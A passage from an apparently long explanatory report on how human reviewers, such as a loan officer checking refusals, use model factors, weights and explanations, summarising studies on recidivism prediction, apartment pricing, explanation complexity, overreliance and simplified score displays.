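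If income and balance are unrelated (c = 0), this comes to 0.64, so the balance adds a good deal. If their correlation is 0.8, it comes to 0.50, the same as for income alone. The balance still predicts repayment on its own, but the officer gains nothing by reading it as well as income. Reading both may even lead her to judge less accurately, since Karelaia and Hogarth found that people matched the best weights less well when factors overlapped more, even after allowing for the number of factors.

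The exact weights may matter less than one would expect. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a sum can predict well without the best weights. If the factors are on a common scale and we know whether each one counts for or against the applicant, adding them up with equal weights often does nearly as well as the best weighted sum. Hogarth (2006), in *On ignoring scientific evidence*, goes further and describes equal weights as often more accurate than weights estimated from data. One reason is that estimated weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

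Goldsberry's five unrelated skills, with their weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, show how little can be at stake. For k unrelated factors on a common scale, with weights w, the correlation between the weighted sum and a plain total is

Σw / √(k × Σw²) = 1 / √(5 × 0.22) ≈ 0.95

The students' own ratings reached only 0.74, so a calculator that ignored the weights altogether would have done better.

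Equal weighting fails when one factor dominates. If one skill had a weight of 0.8 and the other four had 0.05 each, the same formula would give only 0.55. Equal weighting also fails when a factor points in different directions for different people, as a drop in income in winter does for a roofer and a clerk. And it gives a worthless factor as much influence as a good one, so somebody still has to choose the factors carefully.

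Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule called take-the-best, which uses even less information. For example, if two people apply and the bank has money for one loan, the officer starts with the factor that best separates people who repay from people who don't, perhaps missed payments. If the applicants differ on that factor, she chooses the one who does better on it and stops. If they are the same, she moves on to the next-best factor. In their comparisons, take-the-best did about as well as methods that used every factor.

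The rule gives the same result as the weighted total when each weight is larger than all the smaller ones together, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1, because later factors can never outweigh an earlier one. With Goldsberry's weights, the results can differ. If one applicant is better on the skill that counts for 0.3 and the other is equally far ahead on the three that count for 0.2 each, the rule picks the first, although the second has the higher total. The rule also compares two applicants, while a loan officer usually judges one at a time, so she would need a version that stops at the first factor that settles the case. Any such version can fail when factors interact. If "income has fallen" is enough for a refusal, she stops before asking what the applicant does for a living, which could change how much the fall matters.

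People don't seem to find this shortcut on their own. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, average accuracy was 0.51 when the weights fell off that steeply, compared with 0.66 when all factors counted equally. So a bank that wanted officers to check factors in order of importance would have to tell them the order.

Hogarth reports that banks and finance companies often grant credit using a handful of variables, sometimes only one or two. *Psychological AI* describes a similar approach to predicting whether defendants will appear in court. The method, select-regress-and-round, selects a few factors and rounds their weights, giving up precision to predict better. But a model that predicts well from five factors does not prove that a person will use the same five well. Slovic's handicappers are more direct evidence that people can work well from a short list, since they picked as many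 winners with five variables of their own choosing as with 40.

### Predicting reoffending from short and long descriptions

The best-known comparison of people and algorithms on a short list of factors is *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). The algorithm was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida, with each defendant's age, sex, current charge, and adult and juvenile record. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. They were correct 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

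Readers have often taken this as a comparison between a handful of factors and 137, the number that Dressel and Farid gave for COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputes that figure. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess defendants' needs. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but if it is right, the two sides had about the same number of factors.

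According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, Dressel and Farid also built a simple model that used the seven characteristics participants saw and was right 66.6% of the time. Their model with only age and total previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS. The company objects that the researchers probably developed and tested the two-factor model on the same data, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

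In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to three more sets of cases. Each of the 645 online participants estimated the probability of reoffending for 50 people and earned more for accurate estimates. The study replicated the result under the original conditions, where participants got 64% right, COMPAS 65%, and a simple model trained on separate cases 68%.

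Lin and colleagues then withheld feedback from some participants. This made little difference on the original cases, where 48% of defendants reoffended, but it mattered much more for violent crime, where only 11% did. Participants who learned the answer after each case got 83% right by the end. Those without feedback got 60% right because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare violent reoffending was. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as predicting that nobody would reoffend.

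Such feedback is rare in courts, where judges may never hear what happened to the people they sentence. Dressel and Farid replied in Scientific American that people who make these predictions at work have experience that online participants lack, so feedback does not make the original experiment unrealistic. That defence is weaker for a loan officer who reviews refusals, because she never learns which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

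In the pooled lens model studies, however, Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that feedback on outcomes improved performance, though information about how the factors relate to the outcome did help. The two results are compatible, because feedback in Lin's experiment corrected estimates that were consistently too high, and a correlation does not measure that error.

To test longer descriptions, Lin and colleagues used two sets of people whom officials had assessed with another tool, the LSI-R. They describe the comparison as one between five risk factors and the same five plus ten more. According to their methods section, however, the short descriptions in these two sets gave only three facts (age, sex and number of past arrests), while the long ones gave twelve (age, sex and a sentence on each of ten factors, such as employment, friends and drug use).

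The longer descriptions hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, for people or for models. This measure was too coarse, because almost everyone's risk was below 50%, so the best prediction was nearly always "no". Lin and colleagues did find a difference in how well people and algorithms ranked the cases by risk. With short descriptions, people without feedback ranked them about as well as the algorithms did. With long ones, the algorithms improved but the people barely did. For the long descriptions, the table gives the share of reoffenders that each ranking placed in its riskier half. A random ranking would place 50% there.

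| Cases | People | LSI-R | Lin and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probationers, 9% of whom returned to prison | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| People under supervision, 29% of whom police rearrested | 57% | 62% | 66% |

The extra facts helped people little but did not make them perform worse, so this experiment does not support the idea that twelve factors overload a reviewer. A bank could reasonably conclude that the model should use factors of this kind but the officer's screen need not show them all. But Lin and colleagues included only relevant facts, and they point out that real case files also contain irrelevant and distracting ones, such as the defendant's manner in court. Those could do more harm, as the team names did to Hall's basketball fans.

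Limiting how much people can look up may help them to ignore irrelevant material. In *How context influences the processing of relevant information and judgment accuracy* (Rieu, Loibl and Leuders, 2024), 81 trainee mathematics teachers were asked to work out why imaginary pupils were getting decimals wrong. A pupil who thinks that 1.74 is less than 1.312 may be comparing 74 with 312, or may be ignoring the decimal point and comparing 174 with 1,312. To find out which, the trainee has to choose another problem on which the two mistakes would give different answers. When the researchers restricted the information available, trainees chose a larger share of useful problems, which in turn improved their judgements. The trainees had no experience of the task. The study also concerned what they chose to collect, so it is better evidence for limiting how much an officer can request than for removing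 information from her file.

### Facts that the model lacks

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies and found that statistical predictions were better than clinicians' judgements. A later analysis of 136 studies, which Hogarth cites, found that clinicians did better in a few studies, but not systematically in any type of case.

Meehl also described an exception. A model may predict very well how often a man goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can predict that he will stay at home tonight. The roofer's signed contract for the spring is a similar fact. If the officer had only the same 40 factors as the model, she could do little more than catch errors in them, but a fact the model lacks gives her a good reason to overrule it.

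A short list can easily leave such facts out, because people usually choose factors by how well they predict on average. Suppose that half of the applicants the model refuses would repay, and that one in 200 of those refused has a signed contract that makes repayment certain. Across all refusals, having a contract would have a correlation of only about 0.07 with repayment, so it would come near the bottom of any such ranking, even though everyone with a contract would repay.

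The lens model equation captures the effect of such facts in C, as long as the weighted sums do not include them. When the officer approves a man because of his contract, her judgement differs from what her usual weights predict, and when he repays, the outcome differs from what the best weighted sum predicts in the same direction. In the first example, where Re was 0.70 and Rs was 0.90, raising C from 0 to 0.3 would add 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.44, or about 0.09, to an accuracy of 0.63, which is more than the accuracy the officers lost when the bank added 15 factors.

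Karelaia and Hogarth found that in tasks with more than three factors, accuracy averaged 0.62 when people had to find or assess the factors themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. C was also higher when people found their own factors, which Karelaia and Hogarth take as a sign that people were using information the investigators had not recorded. The tasks and participants differed, so the way people got the information may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a reason to let an officer telephone the applicant.

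A fact justifies adjusting the model's score only if the model has not already taken it into account. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) warns that people will otherwise count it twice. Suppose four out of five applicants like the roofer repay, so his odds of repaying are 4 to 1. A recent fall in his income halves the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, and the model's score already reflects this. If the officer marks him down again for the fall, she halves the odds a second time and puts his chance at 50%. To avoid this, she needs to know what the model has taken into account.

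### How well people use private information

Professional radiologists made much the same mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the system lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions made no difference on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations, though both rested partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this second error correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, the value of AI help depends partly on what it adds to the person's existing knowledge.

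Another error is to give the model the same weight in every case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they know something useful. Suppose an officer always takes the midpoint. The model gives the roofer a 30% chance of repaying. She has seen the contract and would say 90%, so she settles on 60%, which is too low. For the next applicant, she has only an impression and no private facts. She would say 50% and the model gives 80%, so she settles on 65%, even though the model's estimate is better.

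Forecasting experiments have had mixed results on how well people use information that a model lacks. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews one in which people had temperature data that the statistical model did not. They used the data, but not as well as they could have, and did not learn to rely on it more over time. In another experiment, the extra information consisted of rumours and similar reports. Participants made good use of the correct ones and quickly recognised the incorrect ones.

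In experiments on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI. Agarwal and Moehring recommend automating the cases in which the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. A bank that must have a person review every refusal could not fully adopt this. The AI's confidence also doesn't help in broken-leg cases, where the decisive fact is missing from the model's data, because the model can still be very sure of its prediction.

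An older study suggests another way to divide the work, in which people assess the separate factors and a model combines them. Hogarth recounts that in 1972 Hillel Einhorn asked cancer specialists to examine biopsy slides, rate several signs of disease and then judge how severe the disease was overall. A statistical model that combined the doctors' ratings of the signs predicted how long patients survived better than the doctors' overall judgements did. The doctors were still needed, because nobody else could read the slides. Similarly, a loan officer could establish whether the contract is genuine and what it is worth, and the bank's software could work out how much difference it makes.

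### A selection procedure for the loan file

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for choosing which factors a reviewer sees. The procedure below combines the findings above for an officer who has to spot wrong refusals.

1. **List the likely errors and the facts that would reveal them.** For the roofer, these are a monthly income in the box for annual income, a fall in income that is normal for his trade, and a contract that the application form never asked about.

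2. **Merge factors that overlap.** Last month's income, income over three months and the current bank balance can become one line showing income for each of the past 12 months. One overlap is worth keeping on purpose. If the form gives his annual income as 3,000 and his bank account received 36,000 over the year, the officer can see at once that somebody has made a mistake. The second figure adds little to the prediction, but she needs it to check the first.

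3. **Keep interacting factors together.** If the fall in income is on the screen, his trade and the month must be there too, and so must any illness and insurance payments. Showing the fall by itself could mislead her more than leaving out all of them.

4. **Rank the remaining groups by what each one adds.** The bank can use past loans with known outcomes to find the group that best predicts repayment, then the one that improves the prediction most once the first is in place, and so on. A factor that does well alone may add nothing by this stage.

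5. **Add groups one at a time and test the officers.** They should judge different past loans at each length, because a second look at the same loan could change their judgement by itself. If accuracy rises from 0.48 to 0.52 with the fifth group and falls to 0.49 with the sixth, the bank should stop at five. The lens model equation can help to explain the fall. If G has dropped, officers may need to be told how much each factor matters. If Rs has dropped, the screen could do the adding up for them.

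6. **Reserve a place for facts outside the model.** The officer could ask every refused applicant whether he expects any change in his income that the form did not cover. The screen should mark the answer as missing from the score and mark the other factors as included, so that she doesn't count them twice.

7. **Keep the full file within reach.** Leaving a factor off the screen does not take it out of the model, and the officer may need to check it. If officers keep opening the same hidden factor before they overturn a refusal, it belongs on the main screen.

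The officer's screen might then show the roofer's debts, missed payments, monthly income next to his trade, and declared income next to his bank deposits. The contract would appear below these, marked as new to the model. The officer would still have to check that the contract is genuine and that the work starts before the roofer's first repayments are due.

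## Showing the reviewer how the model reached its decision

The loan officer's shortened screen does not show why the model gave the roofer only 570 points. The bank could explain the score with a list of the points for each factor, a chart of the factors that counted most, or a paragraph of reasons. But in some experiments, people who could see how a model worked caught fewer of its mistakes than people who could not.

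In most of these experiments, people saw a machine's output before they gave their final answer. That makes the evidence closer to real review than Slovic's study of handicappers or Goldsberry's of job applicants, although most participants were laypeople.

### Pricing apartments with a clear or black-box model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used a model to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Some had a clear model, which showed its internal weights on the screen, while others had a black-box model, which showed only the inputs and the output.

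Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model used either all eight or only two, bathrooms and floor area. People with the clear two-factor model saw this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet therefore comes to $840,000. The researchers gave the eight-factor model the same fixed amount and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, then fitted weights for the other six factors. Each model explained 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions for the ordinary apartments were identical after rounding to the nearest $100,000. The groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

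In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments, learning the real price after each one. They then priced 12 more without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. A fifth group did the task without a model.

The researchers measured how well each person could predict the model by comparing the person's guess at the model's prediction with the actual prediction. They measured how closely the person followed the model by comparing the person's own estimate with that prediction. Following the model was usually wise because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

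On the last two apartments, following was a mistake. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-factor formula prices it at

$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 726 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Of that, $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms. An extra bathroom is worth less in a home with one bedroom, but neither model had a term for this interaction. A missing interaction also caused the roofer's refusal.

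### Predicting, following and correcting the model

People who saw the two-factor formula predicted the model's output better than the other groups did. So a short, visible formula would probably help an officer predict the roofer's score if the debt were halved.

Showing people the formula did not make them follow the model more closely when they should have. On the ordinary apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed the clear two-factor model and the black-box eight-factor model. People with the clear model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. People with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than people without one, but on average they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

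For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's weights gave prices closer to its inflated prediction than people with a black-box model did. The apartment was invented, so there was no sale price to check their answers against, but people without a model priced it lower than any group that had one.

For the real two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. In an unplanned comparison, however, people who saw the weights were further from the actual sale price, and people with no model came closest to it.

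New York prices are unusually high, which might have made participants reluctant to challenge the model. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, which brought them close to typical American ones. This time they predicted in advance that people with clear models would correct the errors less. The prediction was correct for the three-bathroom apartment. For the two-bathroom one, how far people departed from the model again did not differ significantly. The small difference in stated confidence did not recur.

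### The clear eight-factor model

In these experiments, people corrected the price predicted for the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see the model's weights, but there was no strong sign that the number of factors affected how much they corrected it. The evidence against showing many weights comes from the ordinary apartments, where people who could see the weights of the eight-factor model were the worst at predicting the model, departed from its predictions the most, and made the largest errors in their own estimates.

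Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparisons that singled out this group. In unplanned comparisons across several groups and measures, one group may come last by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because the same group came last on all three measures in both experiments. Overload could explain the result, but so could distrust of the model. The eight-factor formula subtracted money for each additional room to compensate for the overlap between rooms and bedrooms, and participants may have trusted the model less because they thought this was a mistake.

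Cutting the bank officer's list from 40 weights to two may not fully remove the officer's difficulty, because seeing just two weights made participants worse at correcting the model's error on the strange apartment.

### Estimating first and highlighting unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in a clear model overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people may instead have been anchoring, or staying near a number in front of them. Their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, while those with a black-box model had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that it would allow for the odd layout.

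In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's predictions and gave final estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a measure of how far people move towards what an adviser tells them. If u₁ is the person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate, then

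weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Suppose someone prices the three-bathroom apartment at $900,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.1 million. The weight of advice is the $200,000 change in their estimate divided by the $600,000 gap between their first estimate and the prediction, or about 0.33. It is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. The measure distinguishes people who moved toward the model's prediction from people who agreed with it from the start, whose final estimates could be the same. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers excluded those cases.

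The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-factor model and the black-box eight-factor model. Describing the black-box predictions as those of a human expert made no significant difference either. People with clear models no longer did significantly worse on the unusual apartments.

That last result fits the overload explanation, because people who have just priced a one-bedroom apartment themselves may already have noticed its three bathrooms. It also fits anchoring, because the number on the screen during the final estimate was the person's own price instead of their guess at the model's price. The experiment therefore gives some support to having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output, but it doesn't show why this might work.

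In a pilot for this experiment, people priced one apartment, saw the model's prediction for it, revised their price and moved on to the next. Those with the clear two-factor model soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the formula. A loan officer who saw the weights every day might do the same, and her own judgement of the roofer would then be a poor check on the model.

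The fourth experiment removed the guess from the screen. It had 800 participants and used only the two-factor model, either clear or black-box. For the strange apartments, half of the participants saw a red message telling them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. One of these was the same three-bathroom apartment as before. The other was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the formula gives $1.14 million.

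Without the message, people who saw the weights once again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people departed further from the model, and the difference between the clear and black-box versions was not significant. The researchers tested that difference separately with and without the message. Finding a significant difference only without the message is weaker evidence that the message changed the effect of the weights than a direct test would provide.

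The clear model in this experiment added only two weights and a fixed amount to the screen, which people can probably handle, so "overload" may also be too strong a word for what happened. The numbers may have distracted people from the apartment, much as team names distracted people from the statistics in the experiments by Hall and colleagues. If so, a shorter explanation would not necessarily help the officer, but a message such as "income fell, but this applicant works in a seasonal trade" might.

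To write such a message, someone must know what is unusual about the case. The experimenters knew because they had chosen the apartments. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, which could work for strange combinations in the bank's data. But it could not detect the roofer's spring contract, because the contract is not in the data.

### Who can use the weights

The apartment experiments covered one kind of error, a prediction that was too high for an unusual case. Seeing the weights may be more useful when a weight itself is objectionable. If the bank's model deducted 60 points for living in a certain district, a reviewer who saw only the score would not know about the deduction.

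Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relied on the weights to build their test. They saw that the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and worked out which apartments it would overprice. They had time to study the formula and were looking for its faults, whereas participants were paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 to price a series of apartments. This suggests the bank should give the weights to the people who examine the model before it goes into use, even if the officers who handle individual files do better without them.

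The researchers also suggest hiding the weights until a reviewer asks for them, but they did not test this. Their results also don't show how a trained loan officer would behave. She might recognise an odd file at once, because she knows more about borrowers than most people know about Manhattan property. The participants with the two-factor model were in an unusual position because they could see six facts that it ignored, and they may have thought it too crude.

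### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

If the officer gets an explanation, its form affects how long she needs to understand it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines in an explanation, the number of terms in a line, the number of new concepts and how often variables recurred. They measured how long people took to respond in two subject areas, one of them recipes.

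Introducing new concepts slowed responses the most. It could add around 20 seconds, while making the explanation longer could add around ten. The effect of new concepts was significant in both subject areas, but the effect of the number of lines was significant only for recipes. Repeating variables had no significant effect in either area.

Lage and colleagues call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but the concepts saved readers no effort because readers had not yet learned them. If the bank's explanation reads "refused because of income instability" and defines income instability elsewhere as a fall of over 20% within three months, the officer has to find the definition, understand it and apply it to the roofer. An earlier version of the research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), found that people responded faster and were more satisfied when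 an explanation left a new concept implicit than when it defined the concept explicitly. The bank might therefore save more time by writing "income fell by more than 20% in three months" than by shortening the explanation.

In the 2018 experiments, complexity had much less effect on accuracy than on time and satisfaction. People apparently coped with a harder explanation by spending longer on it, which an officer with a daily quota may not be able to do. Goldsberry's students became less accurate when she cut their time, so harder explanations could lead to more errors at the bank, though Lage and colleagues did not test this.

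### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An officer who could understand an explanation may still decide it is not worth reading. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

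Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money people could earn. Mazes suit this kind of test because a solution can be much easier to check than to find. A person may need minutes to find the way out of a large maze but only seconds to follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall.

The same reasoning could apply to lending, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that one refusal in 20 is wrong, and that the officer would spend up to 40 minutes to catch a wrong one. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth her spending up to 40 / 20, or two, minutes on each file. She will sign without checking if a check takes ten minutes, but she will check if the screen puts the roofer's declared income beside his bank deposits and comparing them takes 30 seconds.

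This helps explain why the weights in the apartment experiments helped participants so little. Participants could use them to check the model's multiplication, but still had to work out what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was worth. In the roofer's case, one weight might save the officer some work. If she saw "fall in income: −40" next to his trade, she would know that the refusal depended on that deduction, since he would have 610 points without it, but she would still need to know that roofers earn less in winter.

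Many explanations do not make checking easier, and they often have little effect on overreliance. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on the factors, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome.

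*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a more favourable result. Non-experts checked quality scores from an AI system, and those who saw explanations overruled 79.1% of its wrong scores, compared with 65.8% for those using a black-box version. This is a large benefit by the standards of this literature. The explanations did not simply make people more suspicious, since those who saw them also accepted slightly more of the correct scores (95.2% against 92.9%).

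*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports another benefit in an online study of parole decisions. The researchers simulated the recommendations and explanations to control how biased each recommendation was. They acknowledge that this limits what the study can show about real AI systems, particularly how persuasive those systems are.

### Explanations that people skip

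Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare forms of explanation in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* and found that many participants had barely looked at them. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first prediction from a student's grades, credits, family background and tuition payments, then a final one after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

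One group received no explanation. The others saw how much each factor had counted, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw this case, 87% missed the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that participants were not taking the task seriously. But those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took over 20 seconds, perhaps because harder cases took longer. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on.

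Throughout the study, people spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. That is sensible if two judgements are better than one, but it makes shared errors easier to miss. If an officer and the model both wrongly treat the roofer's fall in income as a bad sign, she is less likely to read the explanation because they agree.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, which was no better than the AI's own 73%. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text changed their minds without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with AI experience who saw the text switched 51% of the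 time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

These results are exploratory, because Spillner and colleagues had planned to answer different questions. They also tested the text and the bar chart in a later round, with a different AI system from the one used for highlighting and no explanation, so the format may not account for all of the difference between the groups.

Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acting as loan officers reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI system had rated one applicant as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. They were more likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on the loan being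 repaid.

Under the proposal to hide a model's weights until the reviewer requests them, officers with a financial reason to follow the model might never make the request. A bank could require them to open the explanation, but many of Spillner's participants did not read an explanation closely even when it was in front of them.

### Written reasons from language models

Language models can give a paragraph of reasons with any recommendation. The apartment formula was exactly how the model calculated its price, but a language model generates its reasons as text, just as it generates its recommendation. The reasons can therefore sound convincing without describing what led to the recommendation.

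Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this kind of explanation with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 entries in a health competition should go on to the next round. They randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI help, a recommendation from GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model), or a GPT-4 recommendation with written reasons.

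Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than screeners without it. Written reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, which a screener could check against the facts of the entry. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

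Mouse records suggested that some screeners examined the reasons critically. Screeners who clicked more on an objective recommendation to reject were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with reasons. However, the clicking may not have caused the overrides, because screeners who already doubted a recommendation could have clicked more to find grounds for overriding it.

A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions by the same number of screeners as the earlier paper. According to its abstract, both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no help, but the written reasons brought no further improvement and may have led people to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. The working-paper abstract, reproduced on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology,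 Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), attributes the extra reliance to the high cognitive load of rapid screening. But the three conditions differed in AI help, not in load, so comparing them cannot show that load was the cause.

The conclusion has since become less favourable to written reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which quotes a newer version of the research, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post, adds that the researchers judged decisions against the opinions of four experts. Screeners who were given reasons more often rejected entries that those experts would have kept. Expert opinion is not the same as a project's eventual success. The loan officer's bank would have a firmer standard, because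 it could check whether its loans were repaid.

Another 2026 experiment shows the need for caution about striking figures in this field. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes research by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. People recovered from an AI system's mistakes 16.2% of the time when the AI gave a written explanation and 37.5% of the time when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The first version of the paper presented this as a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026, the researchers posted a retitled revision. It reported that the differences between the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055) and concluded that no single kind works for every task.

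In the first version, the poor result for explanations came from visual puzzles. On logic problems in words, written explanations led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, possibly because readers can check a written argument line by line, whereas they still have to check a written account of a picture against the picture itself.

Medical training may not remove the problem. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help. Adding explanations to the AI's prediction did more harm than good in some situations.

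The MIT Solve experiment also showed a difference between reasons that people can and cannot check, since written reasons had extra influence only when the grounds were subjective. If the bank gives its officers written reasons, "declared annual income of 3,000, but deposits of 36,000" is therefore safer than "the applicant's finances appear unstable". The officer can check the first against the roofer's bank statement in a few seconds, but she has nothing to look up for the second.

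## Simplifying and arranging the display

The loan officer would need a long time to read a checkable reason for each of the roofer's 40 factors, even if only a few of them mattered. The bank may prefer a simplified view, a display that leaves out, groups or summarises part of what the decision is based on. It can show only the factors that contributed the most points, use a simpler model, summarise the file in words, or keep every factor but arrange them in groups or stages.

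Each way of simplifying or arranging the display hides something different, so the clue that would alert the officer differs. In most of the experiments below, people studied a model, looked up facts or made their own predictions. They had to accept or reject a machine's answer in only a few.

### Showing only the largest contributions

Suppose the bank's model starts every applicant at 635 points, then adds or deducts points for each of the 40 factors. The bank lends at 600 or above, so it refuses anyone whose contributions total less than −35. A café owner's contributions total −42, which leaves him with 593 points and a refusal. The officer's screen lists the five largest:

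| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payment last year | −15 |
| Debts compared with income | −11 |
| Ten years with the same bank | +11 |
| Less than a year at his address | −8 |
| Recent fall in income | −7 |

These add up to −30, which would give him 605 points, enough for approval. The other 35 factors together took off another 12 points, but the officer cannot see them. If she adds up the displayed factors, she may overturn a refusal that was right by the bank's rules, or report a fault in software that is working properly. Otherwise, she may uphold the refusal for five reasons that do not account for it.

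One line for the remainder repairs the display:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Five factors listed above | −30 |
| 35 other factors | −12 |
| Total | −42 |
| Lowest total for approval | −35 |

The figures now add up, and the officer can see that the small factors tipped the decision, but she still doesn't know which ones. The 12 points could come from many tiny deductions, or from 40 points of deductions offset by 28 points of additions. One of the factors could also contain a clerk's mistake. If it counted as −4 when it should have been +4, correcting it would bring the total to −34, and the café owner would get his loan.

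The screen could open the full list automatically whenever the five largest factors alone would give the opposite decision. That would work here, but it would miss a case in which the five added up to −38 and the rest to −4. The same mistake by the clerk would matter just as much there, even though the short list would seem to explain the refusal. So the screen would also need to open the full list for applicants close to the limit.

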